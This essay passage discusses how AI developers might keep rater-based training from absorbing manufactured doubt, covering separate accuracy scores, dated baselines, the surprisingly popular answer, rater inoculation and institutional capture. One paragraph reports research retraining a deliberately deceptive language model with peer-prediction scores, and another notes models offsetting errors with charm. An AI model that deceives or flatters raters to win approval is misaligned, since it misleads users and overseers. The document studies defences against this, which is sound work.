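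In the example of the 20 studies, giving the propagandist's repeats of the five contrary studies a quarter of the usual weight would raise a fully informed reader's confidence in the truth from 53 to 90 percent. For a reader who received only those five studies, confidence would rise from 2 to just 14 percent, still below the 25 percent they started with.

Discounting company-funded research also loses good work. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming accurately, and a rule against using company research would have excluded their projections. A developer would do better to look harder at a company-funded study's methods, such as its choice of rats, than to disregard the study.

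### Separate scores and dated baselines

Ratings often mix several judgements. A person may call an answer unhelpful because it is false, because it sounds smug or because they dislike the policy it seems to favour. A developer could ask raters for separate scores and require an answer to pass on accuracy before its tone counts.

In this invented example, each score is the share of raters who approve.

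| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Average | Passes a 60% accuracy test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but blunt | 80% | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| False but polished | 40% | 90% | 65% | No |

Separate scores would stop a model from offsetting errors with charm. They might also reduce partisan conflict, because a rater who opposes a carbon tax could say so without marking down the science. Furman gives an example of a clear split between scientific findings and policy. The US Food and Drug Administration found an emergency contraceptive safe and effective for all ages, but the government kept limits on sales to girls under 17 until the courts intervened.

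Raters who have been misled about the facts will still give the wrong accuracy score. Technical numbers can also reflect value judgments. A consumer price index, for instance, depends on how much weight statisticians give to different kinds of household, and it takes some training in economics to notice that choice. If facts and values are strictly separated, raters could treat a reasonable complaint about the choice as a factual error.

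A dated baseline is meant to detect drift. The developer records how much each group approves of an answer and what evidence is available on that date, then investigates if approval later changes much more than the evidence does. The fall in Republican belief in human-caused warming since 2001 should trigger an investigation, whether or not anyone planned it, because the evidence grew stronger over the same period.

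The baseline's date matters a great deal. A baseline taken from US doctors in 1960, when most did not yet call smoking a major cause of lung cancer, would have preserved the tobacco industry's success in creating doubt. A 1980 baseline for ulcers would have made the growing acceptance that bacteria cause them look like an attack. An alarm should therefore lead the developer to reread the evidence, and should never automatically restore the old answer.

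### The surprisingly popular answer

One method can overrule a majority without an answer key. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. The method picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted:

surprise = actual share giving the answer − average predicted share

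Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also realise that many others don't.

Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 90 percent of the group to agree. The other 35 say no and expect 70 percent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 70, or 83 percent. Only 65 percent said yes, which is 18 points below the prediction, so "no" wins because it was 18 points more popular than predicted.

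Prelec and colleagues proved that this method finds the answer best supported by the available evidence if people reason ideally and agree on how likely people would be to give each answer if it were true or false. They tested it on 490 questions, with participants including students, dermatologists judging skin lesions and art dealers judging prices. It made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48 percent fewer on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general-knowledge questions.

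Whether the method would resist manufactured doubt depends on what raters believe about one another. Suppose a campaign has reduced support for the accurate answer on global warming to 48 percent.

| Raters' predictions of support for the accurate answer | Average prediction | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its supporters expect 45%, doubters expect 30% | 37% | Accurate |
| Its supporters expect 75%, doubters expect 50% | 62% | Doubtful |

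A campaign that exaggerates the number of doubters could therefore backfire, because people would expect more doubt than there is. It would do better to change minds without anybody noticing.

The method might have helped Marshall. If 5 percent of specialists had accepted the bacterial explanation when the average prediction was 2 percent, the method would have selected it. But the method can also favour a small group of cranks. People who believe in a secret cover-up also expect most others to disagree with them, and if 12 percent believe in it when people predict 8 percent, the method selects the cover-up as the "correct" answer even though 88 percent reject it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when the available evidence is misleading, and a doubt campaign supplies misleading evidence.

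Raters can also cheat. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method assumes people do not answer strategically. If the 65 people who answered yes about Philadelphia predicted only 40 percent agreement, the average prediction would fall to 50.5 percent and "yes" would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions as well as surprisingly common answers.

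Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a related idea, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model estimates how likely one answer is before and after reading another:

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before)

If reading the first answer doubles the estimated probability of the second, the first answer earns a score of ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive, and it regained most of its lost truthfulness. The model computing the scores was about one-sixtieth the size of the retrained model and had no answer key.

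This is an impressive result against deceptive models. The theorem behind it shows that honest reporting is a stable strategy if everyone starts from the same background beliefs, and approximately stable if the pool is large and varied enough. Honest reporting doesn't help if all the models have learned the same false claim, because each model's wrong answer will then predict the others' wrong answers very well.

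### Preparing raters for misleading arguments

A developer could also try to protect raters before they rate anything. In a 2017 experiment published in *Global Challenges*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, both before and after showing them various messages. The misleading message was a petition against climate science, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists.

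| What participants saw | Change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| The true figure, 97% | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| The true figure, then the petition | less than +1 point |
| The same, with a general warning about misleading tactics | +6 points |
| The same, with a detailed warning about this petition | +13 points |

The detailed warning explained that some signatures were fake and that fewer than 1 percent of the signatories had a background in climate science. This warning preserved about two-thirds of the true figure's effect, while the general warning preserved about one-third. The warnings worked about equally well for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

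John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported a similar result in *PLoS ONE* the same year. Misinformation about scientific agreement made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of human-caused warming and opponents of free markets more accepting. A warning that used a tobacco advertisement to explain the use of fake experts neutralised this polarising effect. This is encouraging for two-sided approval, because a warning about a technique doesn't have to criticise either party.

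Statements of scientific consensus change what people think scientists believe much more than they change people's own views. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues (2024) tested such statements about climate change on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised belief in climate change and its human cause by only 0.06 to 0.10. They worked somewhat better on right-leaning people, who had larger misperceptions to correct.

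The wording of the rating task could therefore matter more than the warning. Raters who have just read a consensus statement may do fairly well if the developer asks which answer matches what scientists think, but hardly better than before if asked which answer they prefer. The first question trains the AI to match expert consensus as the public reports it, so it would have produced the wrong answer on ulcers.

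Warnings given outside the laboratory seem to have smaller effects. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube, viewers became about 5 percent better at recognising the techniques. Warnings may also make people too suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games designed to teach people to spot false news, and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any item false, without improving their ability to tell true from false. Raters trained this way might reject both honest dissent and sound science. A drug company in 1984 could also have used such a warning to discredit honest dissenters as fringe doctors with miracle cures.

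### The capture objection

Most of these defences rely on something other than the raters' approval, such as an answer key, a list of studies, an old baseline or an official statement of the consensus. Anyone who gains control of the person or institution that chooses it can change what the model learns. In the Soviet Union, biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag, so biologists' agreement with the theory was worthless as evidence. Arthur Caplan's *How stupid has science been?* (2025) accuses the current US government of defunding research and imposing ideological oversight and censorship, but also blames scientists for losing the public's support.

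Capturing an institution can be much faster than persuading the public. Republican belief in human-caused warming fell over decades, whereas the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in a day. The new page would have immediately changed the training target of a model that took its answers from the CDC, but at first it would have had little effect on a model trained on public approval. Someone who trusts neither governments nor AI companies could reasonably prefer public approval, despite its flaws, to an expert body that the wrong people may one day run.

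But the public can be captured too, as the tobacco and climate campaigns showed, so going back to approval only changes which group the manipulator has to reach. A developer can make manipulation harder by consulting several institutions that have different funders and answer to different governments. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of capture, the chance that a majority are captured is about 10 percent with three institutions and 6 percent with five. Independence matters more than the number of institutions. Five agencies under one president would offer little more protection than one, while a health ministry in Denmark and an insurer in Zurich are unlikely to be captured by the same campaign.

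The developer can also publish the sources behind each answer, with dates and reasons for any change. This lets outsiders see when an institution has changed its position without new evidence, though it doesn't prevent capture. After the CDC changed its page, anyone could compare it with the World Health Organization's review.

Dissenters need a place in that record too. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* describes proposals for expert committees to publish minority reports, much as judges on the US Supreme Court publish dissenting opinions. With such reports, the geneticists of 1956 would have had to show their disagreement about radiation. A minority report also gives a doubt campaign an official document to quote, but silencing the minority has risks too. *Weighing the costs* warns that speakers whom universities refuse to host can present themselves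 as victims and feed public distrust of academic research.

A model can state the accepted view plainly and still mention a serious minority, giving it more space if its members have said what result would prove them wrong. Marshall's theory implied that antibiotics should cure ulcers, which other doctors could test on their own patients. Luntz advised emphasising the lack of scientific certainty, but didn't say how much certainty would be enough. A campaign could also learn to propose tests, but researchers could then run them.
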